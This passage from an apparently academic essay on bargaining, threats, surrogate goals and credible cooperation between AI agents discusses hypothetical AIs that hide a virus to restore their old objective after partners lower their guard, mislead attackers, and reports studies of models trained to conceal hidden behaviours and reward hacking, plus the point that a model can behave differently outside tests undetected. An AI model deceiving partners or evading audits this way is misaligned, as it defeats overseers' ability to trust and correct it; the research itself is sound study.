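The bargaining rules described so far take the disagreement point as given, but an agent can shift that point if it is able to hurt the other side when talks fail. A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, even though carrying out the threat would also leave the threatener worse off. An agent that respects its rival's objectives has less reason to make threats, which can spare both of them harm. But it may also become easier to extort, because it has more to lose and is less willing to retaliate.

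### Bargaining with threats

In 1953 John Nash extended his bargaining solution to agents that choose their threats before they negotiate. The result is simplest when the agents can pay each other, so that they can divide a total payoff S in any way they like. Nash's rule then gives both the same gain over the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). Setting u₁ − d₁ equal to u₂ − d₂, with u₁ + u₂ = S, gives

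u₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Suppose S is 10 and each agent would get 2 without a deal. With a deal, each gets 5. Suppose agent 1 can then commit to retaliating if talks fail, which would reduce its own payoff by 1 and agent 2's by 5. The disagreement point moves to (1, −3), and the split becomes 7 and 3. Agent 1's fallback is worse, but it gains 2 from the deal, which is half the difference between the loss it threatens to impose and the loss it would suffer by retaliating.

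Each agent therefore wants to maximise its own disagreement payoff minus the other's. This makes the choice of threats a game of pure conflict, even though both sides benefit from the deal that follows. The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a solution for games with any number of players, uses the same logic. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the CoCo value is found by dividing the players into two coalitions in every possible way, with each coalition maximising its own utility minus the other's.

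The threat works only if agent 1 cannot back out. Once talks have failed, agent 1 gets 2 if it does nothing and 1 if it retaliates, so it would do nothing if it were free to choose. Nash assumed that agents can bind themselves to their threats.

### Giving up threats

If only agent 1 can threaten, renouncing the threat lowers its payoff from 7 to 5. If talks fail one time in ten, renouncing lowers its expected payoff from 6.4 to 4.7. By agent 1's original objective this is a loss, unless the threat makes talks more likely to fail, for instance by making agent 2 too angry to settle. With a failure rate of f, threatening gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 7 − 6f, so renouncing would be better for agent 1 only if the threat raised the failure rate from 10 per cent to more than about 38 per cent.

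The case for restraint is stronger when both agents can threaten. Suppose each ends up with −3 if both carry out their threats. The threats cancel out in Nash's formula, so the agents still agree on 5 each. But if talks fail one time in ten, each expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 4.2, compared with 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 if neither threatens.

| | Agent 2 renounces threats | Agent 2 threatens |
|---|---|---|
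| **Agent 1 renounces threats** | 4.7, 4.7 | 2.4, 6.4 |
| **Agent 1 threatens** | 6.4, 2.4 | 4.2, 4.2 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so two egoists that meet once will both threaten. If they keep meeting, they can promise not to threaten, and each can go back to threatening if the other breaks its promise. Breaking the promise raises an agent's payoff by 1.7 once and lowers it by 0.5 in every later round. This deters an egoist that values the next round's payoff at least 77 per cent as much as the current one's.

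Giving weight to the rival's payoff can also prevent threats, but the weight has to be high because a threat mostly moves payoff from one agent to the other. Threatening an agent that has renounced threats gains the threatener 1.7 and reduces the other agent's payoff by 2.3, so ruling this out takes a weight of about 0.74. If the rival also threatens, the weight must be about 0.82. A limit works more directly, because an agent that refuses to leave its rival with less than the 2 the rival would have had without a deal cannot make the threat. It can still walk away, so it keeps its ordinary bargaining power.

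### How others can exploit respect

Suppose an extortionist cannot harm anything an agent originally cared about, but can reduce the payoff of the agent's neighbour by 10. An egoist would ignore the threat. An agent that gives the neighbour's payoff a weight of one half counts the harm as a loss of 5, so it would rather pay 3 than let it happen. If it pays, it loses 3 by its original objective and gains nothing. The neighbour may be no better off either, since the extortionist had no reason to threaten it until the agent began to care about it. If an agent cares what happens to a rival, the rival can even threaten to harm itself, as hunger strikers do.

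Others can exploit an agent's concern for them without making any threat. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered: Do Nice Guys Finish Last?* that altruism often invites exploitation and can leave every member of a family worse off. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, recall an example about saving for old age. People save too little when they expect their relatives to help them, and everyone would gain if they could all commit themselves not to help. Bernheim and Stark also point out that an altruist who foresees exploitation may take undesirable actions to discourage it.

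Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish. Alger and Weibull analyze this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of their examples, each agent gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

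Concern for the other agent makes defection less tempting. Defecting on a cooperator raises an agent's own payoff by 4 and lowers the other's by 6, so an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of two thirds or more has no reason to defect. But concern also weakens the threat of punishment. Punishing means continuing to defect against a defector, which raises the agent's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 8. An agent with a weight above one quarter would rather return to cooperating, so its threat to punish is not credible.

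| Weight on the other's payoff | When grim trigger sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| **0** | if the next round counts at least 1/2 as much as this one |
| **1/4** | if the next round counts at least 1/3 as much |
| **Between 1/4 and 2/3** | never |
| **2/3 or more** | always |

Either a little concern or a lot of it therefore helps, but agents in between care too much to punish and too little to behave well without punishment. Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, so these agents might still cooperate under a different punishment. Some evidence suggests that altruists punish less. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2009 that American students who were unconditional altruists were less likely to punish people who contributed little to a common fund.

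The gap occurs only when greed is stronger than fear, meaning that an agent gains more by defecting on a cooperator (4 in this example) than by defecting on a defector (2). There is no gap in the dilemma between the two charitable funds, where both gains were 1, or in the table of threats above, where they are 1.7 and 1.8. With a weight of one half, the patience that two agents need to keep a truce on threats would fall from 77 per cent to about 42 per cent.

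### Refusing to give in

The paperclip machine imagined by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström becomes vulnerable to extortion once it begins to care about people, because a group that could credibly threaten to kill many of them could force it to change its objective again. The machine therefore rewrites its utility function once more to make giving in to blackmail enormously unpleasant, and makes sure that potential blackmailers can see this. They will probably leave it alone if they believe it will never give in.

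In the bargaining example, agent 2 could visibly refuse anything less than 5. Agent 1 would then gain nothing from a threat and would lose 1 by carrying it out, so it has no reason to make one. But if agent 1 has already committed itself to the threat, or doesn't believe agent 2 will refuse, the refusal leaves agent 2 with −3 instead of the 3 it would have got by giving in.

An agent that never gives in to blackmail must be able to recognise it. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents dividing $100, one of which won't accept less than $80. They ask how this apparent blackmail differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte without being paid $3.95. The agent may also want to keep bribing some of its enemies to become allies. If it defines blackmail too broadly, it will turn down good deals. In Chicken, each driver can regard the other's refusal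 to swerve as a threat. If both do, and neither ever gives in to threats, they will crash.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

An agent could instead let threats continue but make them harmless if carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about survival, and that Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V is a strong preference that nobody create a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice takes this as seriously as a death threat and may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

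Baumann calls V a surrogate goal. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

Suppose agent 2 in the bargaining example adopts a surrogate goal that it cares about as much as the 5 it could lose, and that agent 1 would lose exactly 1 by attacking this goal, the same as by carrying out its original threat. The split remains 7 and 3, but if talks fail, agent 2 still has 2 by its original objective instead of −3. If talks fail one time in ten, agent 2 expects 2.9 instead of 2.4, and agent 1 still expects 6.4. If both agents can threaten and both adopt surrogate goals, each loses only 1 by its original objective when talks fail, from carrying out its own threat. Each then expects 4.6, almost as much as the 4.7 from mutual renunciation,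 and neither has to trust the other to stop making threats.

Agent 2 still pays when it faces a threat, so the method prevents only the damage from threats that fail. The surrogate goal must also not distract the agent from its other goals, which is why Baumann chose something as rare as a sphere of an exact size. Alice could object to the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat, but she would then have to tell threats from ordinary trade, the same problem that makes refusing blackmail difficult. The surrogate must also be separate from what she already values. If she chose "prevent murder", one death threat from Bob would target both goals. Bob might also threaten her life and the sphere together to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere, which gives Bob an easier way to raise them.

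Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. Once she cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, because nobody can use the sphere against her without knowing that she cares. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier for her to announce the change before making it. If Bob doesn't believe her, he threatens her life as before, and she is no worse off. She may later want to drop the surrogate goal or protect it with another surrogate, so she also needs a commitment to keep it. Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, regards this instability as a fatal flaw, but Baumann does not.

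Baumann's most demanding condition is that the change in Alice's goals should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them more attractive, she will face more extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish her to deter others from doing the same, and they would target what she originally valued. Refusing to give in carries this risk too. Baumann suggests that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal before trying any tougher defence, so that any punishment is directed at the surrogate instead.

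The right balance depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat, which the target may not know. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies a threatener that alone knows how much each act would hurt its reputation or provoke others. Suppose that some threateners would lose 1 by killing Alice and others would lose 3, and that all would lose 2 by making the sphere. Those that would lose 1 by killing her will still threaten her life, while the others will threaten to make the sphere instead and have less to lose from extortion than before. If they would lose just under 1 by making the sphere, all of them would switch, but all would have less to lose from extortion, some of them much less. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles to using surrogate goals.

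Surrogate goals raise a further problem in larger groups. A threat to Alice's life also puts pressure on her relatives. If they have chosen different surrogate goals from hers, a threat to make her sphere doesn't affect them, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. If the whole family chooses the same surrogate goal, each member may end up paying to stop threats that would otherwise have concerned only one of them.

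In a bolder version, carrying out the threat benefits the target. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and visibly acquires a hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original objective. Baumann proposed the same trick and considers it especially fragile.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a language model is advising or acting for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the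 same amount of its own money. The model should give in to both threats equally often. It should also ignore pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second fine-tuned a model on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would ordinary ones. The third divided the task into separate conversations. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one it stood for, and then responded to the rewritten scenario without being told about surrogate goals. This separation matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the conversation revealed that the threat was harmless to its user.

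Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. To look for side effects, the researchers tested the models on 1,216 other scenarios in which they could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not.

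These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some tended never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers wrote prompts that produced more varied responses. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until prompted not to. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

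The experiments also had no real opponent making the threats, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that an opponent would notice this and choose the harmless one. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a real business might answer negative advertising with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

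### Agreements that help however the game goes

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022 called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it. Players can therefore accept such a change without agreeing on who would have won. This helps in games like Chicken, where each player may expect the other to swerve and so see no benefit in a compromise.

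*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken where player 2 can also concede, giving payoffs of 8 and 0. Conceding is always worse for player 2 than swerving, so a rational player 2 never does it. Before they play, the two sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and let the result determine their actual moves and their payments to each other.

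| | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 gives back 3 of its payoff of 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

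Every payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. Halving all payoffs and adding a constant does not change which gambles a player prefers, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. For any pair of choices, neither player is worse off than in the original game and at least one is better off. The agreement has to keep the collision bad, because if two dares on paper led to a payoff of 4 each, both players would dare more readily and could no longer assume that the new game would go like the old one.

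The method assumes that players can make binding commitments together, never choose an action that is always worse than another, and play games with the same structure in the same way. Expected utility theory only partly supports the last assumption. It implies that players have the same strategic reasons in such games, but not that real players will respond to those reasons identically. A simple prompt did not make the language models treat even two closely matched threats alike.

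The renegotiating programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* can achieve such improvements without a joint contract if they can read each other's code.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider can help players in Chicken without the option to concede. The players agree never to collide in the real game. If both write "dare", they instead choose an outcome with a total payoff of 6 and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as if they had collided. They sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. If each player dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, both dare with probability 1/36, so the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Selling it for that much raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The buyer must have no influence on the players, and the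 players must not have committed themselves to reckless strategies beforehand to raise the price.

To see how widely such methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But many games had several possible improvements, and payments generally made it harder to agree on one, because players could use them to shift gains from one side to the other. So players that avoid arguing about who would have won the original game may still have to bargain over how to improve it.

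### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

A threatener keeps its bargaining power under both surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. A bargaining rule could instead be designed to give threats no influence over the outcome. One such rule is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which applies to agents that can pay each other. Suppose Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, and Bob has three options.

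| Bob's choice | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **His favourite** | 0 | 4 |
| **Best in total** | 8 | 2 |
| **Attack Alice** | −10 | 3 |

Under Nash's variable-threat solution, Bob threatens to attack, because attacking gives the largest difference between his payoff and Alice's, which is 13. He ends up with (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 and Alice with −1.5. With a weapon that reduced her payoff to −1,000, he would get 506.5. The ROSE value starts instead from what Bob would do for his own benefit, which is worth 4 to him. Alice pays him 2 to choose the option with the highest total payoff. He gets 4 and she keeps 6, and a more destructive weapon would not increase his payoff.

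When both agents can move, the rule averages over which goes first. Agent 1 gets (S + e₁ − e₂)/2, where S is the highest total available and eᵢ is the most agent i could get by moving first and paying the other just enough to cooperate. This is Nash's formula with e in place of d. If an agent destroys some of its rival's payoff whatever the rival does, the total and the rival's alternative fall by the same amount, so the agent's own e doesn't change.

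The protection is incomplete because an agent can still gain from harm that follows only the responses it dislikes, though the gain depends on how much those responses would have hurt it, not on how badly it can hurt its rival. The rule can also disadvantage people who aren't threatening anyone. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. Neither choice benefits him in itself, so under the rule a customer can get the loaf for a cent. To cover $1 of ingredients, the baker has to agree on a price before he bakes.

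The ROSE value suggests a way to tell blackmail from hard bargaining, which is to check whether an agent would carry out its warning for its own benefit. By this test, a barista who keeps the coffee of a customer who won't pay is bargaining, while Bob's threat to attack Alice is blackmail. But the test takes each agent's current preferences as given. If Bob rewrites his utility function so that attacking Alice is worth 6 to him, the attack becomes his favourite option, and Alice has to pay him 4 instead of 2 to prevent it. Bob therefore gains 2 by his original objective from changing his preferences.

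## Making respect believable

Bob's rewritten preferences bring him a larger payment only if Alice knows about them. An agent that wants credit for respect faces a harder version of this problem, because it usually does best when others wrongly believe it is respectful. In the externality game with κ = 1/2, an agent that gave an egoist's payoff full weight got 0.429, less than the 0.444 it would have got as a known egoist. If it only convinces the egoist that it has this weight, the egoist puts in the same effort as it would for a truly caring partner, 0.714. The pretender can then choose the effort that is best for itself, 0.679, and get 0.460. Because pretending gives the highest payoff of the three here, a rival that knows the game has good reason to doubt any agent that professes respect.

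### Rewriting the objective

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI could overcome this doubt by actually changing what it wants, as their paperclip machine did. Under their three conditions, the change has to advance the AI's old objective. That is likely only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can observe at least part of its objective. An AI far stronger than everyone else has little reason to care how others treat it.

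Such a change can help the AI achieve its old objective because others may respond to the objective itself. If they responded only to its behaviour, the AI could do just as well by keeping that objective and acting differently. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless you change what you value. Behaving as if you had changed would not help, because the villain checks your values and ignores your behaviour.

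An agent can also make a promise believable by changing its own objective. Suppose Alice can be nice or mean to the AI. The AI gains 5 if she is nice, but she will be nice only if she expects a reward, and the AI loses 2 by giving it. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean. If the AI visibly changes its objective so that it dislikes breaking its word more than losing 2, Alice can rely on the reward, and the AI ends up with 3 by its original objective instead of nothing.

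People often keep promises to protect their reputations, but this motive may be weaker for an AI that can rewrite itself. After cheating one partner, it could make itself dislike cheating and so win the trust of new partners. It therefore has less to lose from a bad reputation, and partners who realise this will put less faith in its record of keeping promises.

Once others know that an AI can bind itself in this way, they will also draw conclusions if it does not. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that forces you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. If everyone knew you could cast it by giving something up, not casting it would make you look dishonest, even though nobody would have suspected you if the spell did not exist.

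However, complete honesty can leave an AI worse off. In another example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and just raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 3 if the fields are raided. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence, and the AI loses 5 on average. A known liar loses only 3, because the attacker learns nothing from it and always raids. An AI could avoid this disadvantage by binding itself only to keep its promises, which would win Alice's trust and still let it mislead attackers.

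### A hidden way back

An AI that really changes its objective will sometimes act against its old one, so a temporary change would serve the old objective better than a permanent change. The AI could adopt the new objective and hide a virus near its code that restores the old one after its partners have lowered their guard. The virus would have to work against the AI's will, because by then the AI would no longer want to go back.

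Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that an AI will keep respecting its partners' objectives. An AI carrying such a virus would honestly value its partners' welfare until it reverted, so they would have to check what could change its objective as well as what the objective is now. The changed AI also has to worry that it might revert. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the machine doesn't remember planting a virus, but its earlier self might have falsified its memories, so it devotes a lot of computing power to searching for one and briefly considers destroying itself as a precaution. These searches, and the doubts that remain after them, reduce what an AI can gain by changing its objective. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to settle on objectives that others can easily verify.

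An AI can also lose its original objective through a series of open, voluntary changes. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts an objective that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. The following figures are invented.

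| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the merged objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No alliance** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Alliance, before the third AI appears** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **War with the third AI** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Accepting its demand** | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The first merger doubles the expected number of paperclips. The second is also beneficial according to the merged objective, so both allies accept it. The former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although each merger was beneficial according to the objective it had at the time.

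Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prevent this if, when it first changes its objective, it adds a clause making it strongly averse to any later change that is worse by the original objective. If it added such a clause with every change, it would accept only changes that serve every objective it has ever had. In the example, it would refuse the demand and fight, leaving 40 paperclips instead of none.

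The clause makes the AI a less attractive ally. If the third AI appears, the original thumbtack maximiser would get 40 thumbtacks instead of the 200 it could have had. Miller and colleagues also warn that partners will trust an AI less if its earlier objectives have made its current one easier to change, because the AI might stop valuing thumbtacks at the next revision. Taken literally, the clause only blocks changes. A return to caring about paperclips alone would still have to serve the merged objective, and it normally would not. But the partner has to verify that the old objective can only veto changes and cannot regain control, which is harder than checking a simple sum of two goals. Each further merger also adds a veto, so an AI that has made many alliances may find hardly any new one it can accept.

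### How much deception has to cost

The simplest models that favour moderate respect assume that rivals can see how much weight an agent gives to others' objectives. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Greater cunning directly reduces an agent's fitness, but gives it some chance of fooling a less cunning agent. If it succeeds, it sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about its own next move. If the deception fails, or if the two are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences.

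Let k_n be the cost of cunning at level n, and q_n the chance that an agent at this level fools one at the lowest level, where cunning costs nothing. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as

c = min k_n / q_n,

taking the minimum over all levels above the lowest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than c. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, that gain is 1.

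Suppose only one higher level of cunning is worth considering, and it lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3. If it fools cooperators half the time, c is 0.6. An impostor that defects when it fools its partner and cooperates otherwise gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 = 3.2, more than the honest agents' 3, so impostors spread. If the trick works only a quarter of the time, c is 1.2, and impostors get 2.95 and die out. When cooperation is stable, all agents stay at the lowest level of cunning. If c is too low, no population is stable, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture an endless cycle in which a mixture of deceivers and victims replaces trusting cooperators, who later return.

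Deception in the model is deliberately very powerful, since a victim never learns to discount a convincing story, and cooperation is expected to survive weaker forms of it. A more important assumption is that agents always see each other's preferences when nobody is deceiving them. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer stable, however much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff. Discouraging deception is therefore not enough, because partners must also be able to recognise honest agents reliably.

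### Ways of being believed

An agent can offer several kinds of evidence that it will respect another's objective. Each kind means that pretending takes more resources, is less likely to succeed or brings less benefit.

| Evidence | What it proves | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly signal** | The agent would pay this much to be trusted | Pay, if betrayal will later bring in more |
| **Track record** | It behaved well at the stakes it has faced | Behave well until the stakes are high enough |
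| **Readable code** | How the program will act, if the reader can work it out | Show one program and run another |
| **Third-party audit** | A competent auditor found nothing wrong | Hide what the audit doesn't reach, or capture the auditor |
| **Binding contract** | Breaking the terms would cost more than it gains | Keep the terms and do harm they don't cover |

A costly signal works only if an impostor would lose more by sending it than it could gain, as in Kydd's model of reassurance. Actions can also reveal preferences that an agent would rather hide. Miller and colleagues think that an AI watched by agents of similar intelligence would constantly give away what it cares about, unless it acted against its own interests to mislead them.

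A long track record can reveal still more. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the assumption that players can see each other's preferences by citing proofs that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs correctly will learn each other's utility functions. But they acknowledge that players often have reasons to send false signals. A record is also weak evidence about an agent that has since rewritten its objective. Some interactions offer no chance to build a record. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a nuclear war happens only once. They also describe a model in which news of a betrayal spreads through a social network and others punish the betrayer. As conditions in the model gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

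With a contract, neither party needs to know what the other wants, because even an egoist will keep a deal if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. But contracts need an enforcer, and two great powers or two advanced AIs may not have one. They can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer by taking turns giving up options. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side verifies the other's last step before taking its next. The steps must be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Not every game allows such a sequence, and finding out whether one exists is computationally hard in general. However, cooperation is always attainable if the players can rule out choosing their moves at random. Software may be suited to this, since programmers on each side could take turns adding lines of code that forbid certain strategies.

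An audit can help agents prove their intentions without exposing everything else. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing more. All of them would then have to trust that program instead of each other's claims.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's code can each cooperate on condition that the other does. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine that AI systems now manage the two charitable funds in their Prisoner's Dilemma, and that both systems are open source because donors insist on it. Each fund can submit a program that reads the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

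The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, both get 3. If one fund switched to any other program, CliqueBot would defect against it, and that fund would get at most 2. But a single extra space in one fund's code would make both programs defect, and the funds probably need different code because they support different causes.

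A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise does what its simulated opponent does. When two of them meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and each level above copies it. A fund that always defected against this program would average 2.02, compared with 3 from cooperating.

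Another kind of program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof within a maximum length. No program can exploit it, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector cooperates. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make both cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds and the proof exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses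 that the two programs need not be copies of each other.

The outcome depends heavily on whether a program needs proof before it cooperates or before it defects. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, while DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that DupocBot always defects against CupodBot, which cooperates. The two programs have the same code with the moves swapped, so they must make opposite moves when they meet, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates. With the payoffs used here, CupodBot gets 1 and DupocBot gets 4.

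Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. With eight kinds of program that could read each other fully, every population ended in full cooperation, assuming one answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, 96 per cent did. When programs could learn less about each other, cooperation generally fell. They also proved that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, simple program choices can sustain only the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

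Real programs are much harder to analyse than these. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English and had a language model decide what each one implied. After reading another player's document, a player either shared 60 units equally with them or took them all. Of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking 40.4. Two other language models made the same decision in at least 96 per cent of cases.

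Under Glass's rules, a player gains about as much when another shares with it once as it loses by sharing five times, so a player misread as selfish can lose a lot. The "share if they would share with me" rule is also ambiguous when two players both use it, because it is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. The language model acting as referee chose sharing, so that outcome came from the referee and not from the strategies. More importantly, the referee applied each document exactly as written. An organisation or an AI could publish a generous document and then do something else, so the result shows what agents can gain from legible respect once the problem of enforcement has been solved.

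### Reading a trained model's objective

Publishing a language model's code would reveal little about its objectives, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. Researchers have therefore tried to infer objectives from models' behaviour or internal activity. They plant an objective or habit in a model, so that they know the right answer, and test whether an auditor can find it.

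For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time by conversation alone and 58 per cent of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some of the easier targets but not the harder ones. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, so success with one kind of hidden objective may not carry over to another.

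Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with partners that pass an audit and defects against those that fail. If the audit catches an impostor with probability d, the impostor expects 4(1 − d) + 2d, so pretending earns less than honest cooperation when d is above one half. An impostor would expect 3.29 at the lower detection rate and 2.84 at the higher one. These figures overstate how well the audits work, because the investigator needed only one correct guess in ten and every model had something to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent agent, and each false accusation would deprive both sides of a chance to cooperate. The models and the investigator were also weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and progress in either could change the results.

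Asking a model about its goals is unreliable because it may fail to report a real goal or invent a false one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this never detected the problem when asked to review its own answers. Researchers then trained a separate "honest persona" with access to the same internal states, which revealed and explained the behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that a model with no planted goal will still invent one if its instructions call for it. Invented goals tend to be generic and change between answers, whereas a model with a real goal tends to name the same specific behaviour repeatedly. An agent that had learned to tell a consistent false story would defeat a test based on this difference.

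Inspecting a model's internals can work well under controlled conditions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, one of them to promote a fictional dessert brand. They found internal traces of each objective. Suppressing these traces stopped the models from expressing the objectives and did not make the objectives appear in ordinary answers. But the researchers knew which questions would bring the objectives out, and they caution that suppression can make a model's answers generic.

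A partner will find it harder to learn how much weight a model gives to the partner's welfare than to find a planted slogan, since the weight may affect the model's choices only when a great deal is at stake. Duclaux and colleagues also derive from their result about programs that look alike that a model can act differently on any input outside a behavioural test without the tester noticing. Tests therefore deter betrayal only if the model can't tell them from the real situation.

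## Building respect into learning agents

Designers can write respect into the reward that an agent learns from, instead of searching a finished model for signs of it. Most research on this uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected and less likely if it brought less. An independent learner learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

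Suppose two independent learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y, A's average payoff is

V_A = 2 − x + 2y.

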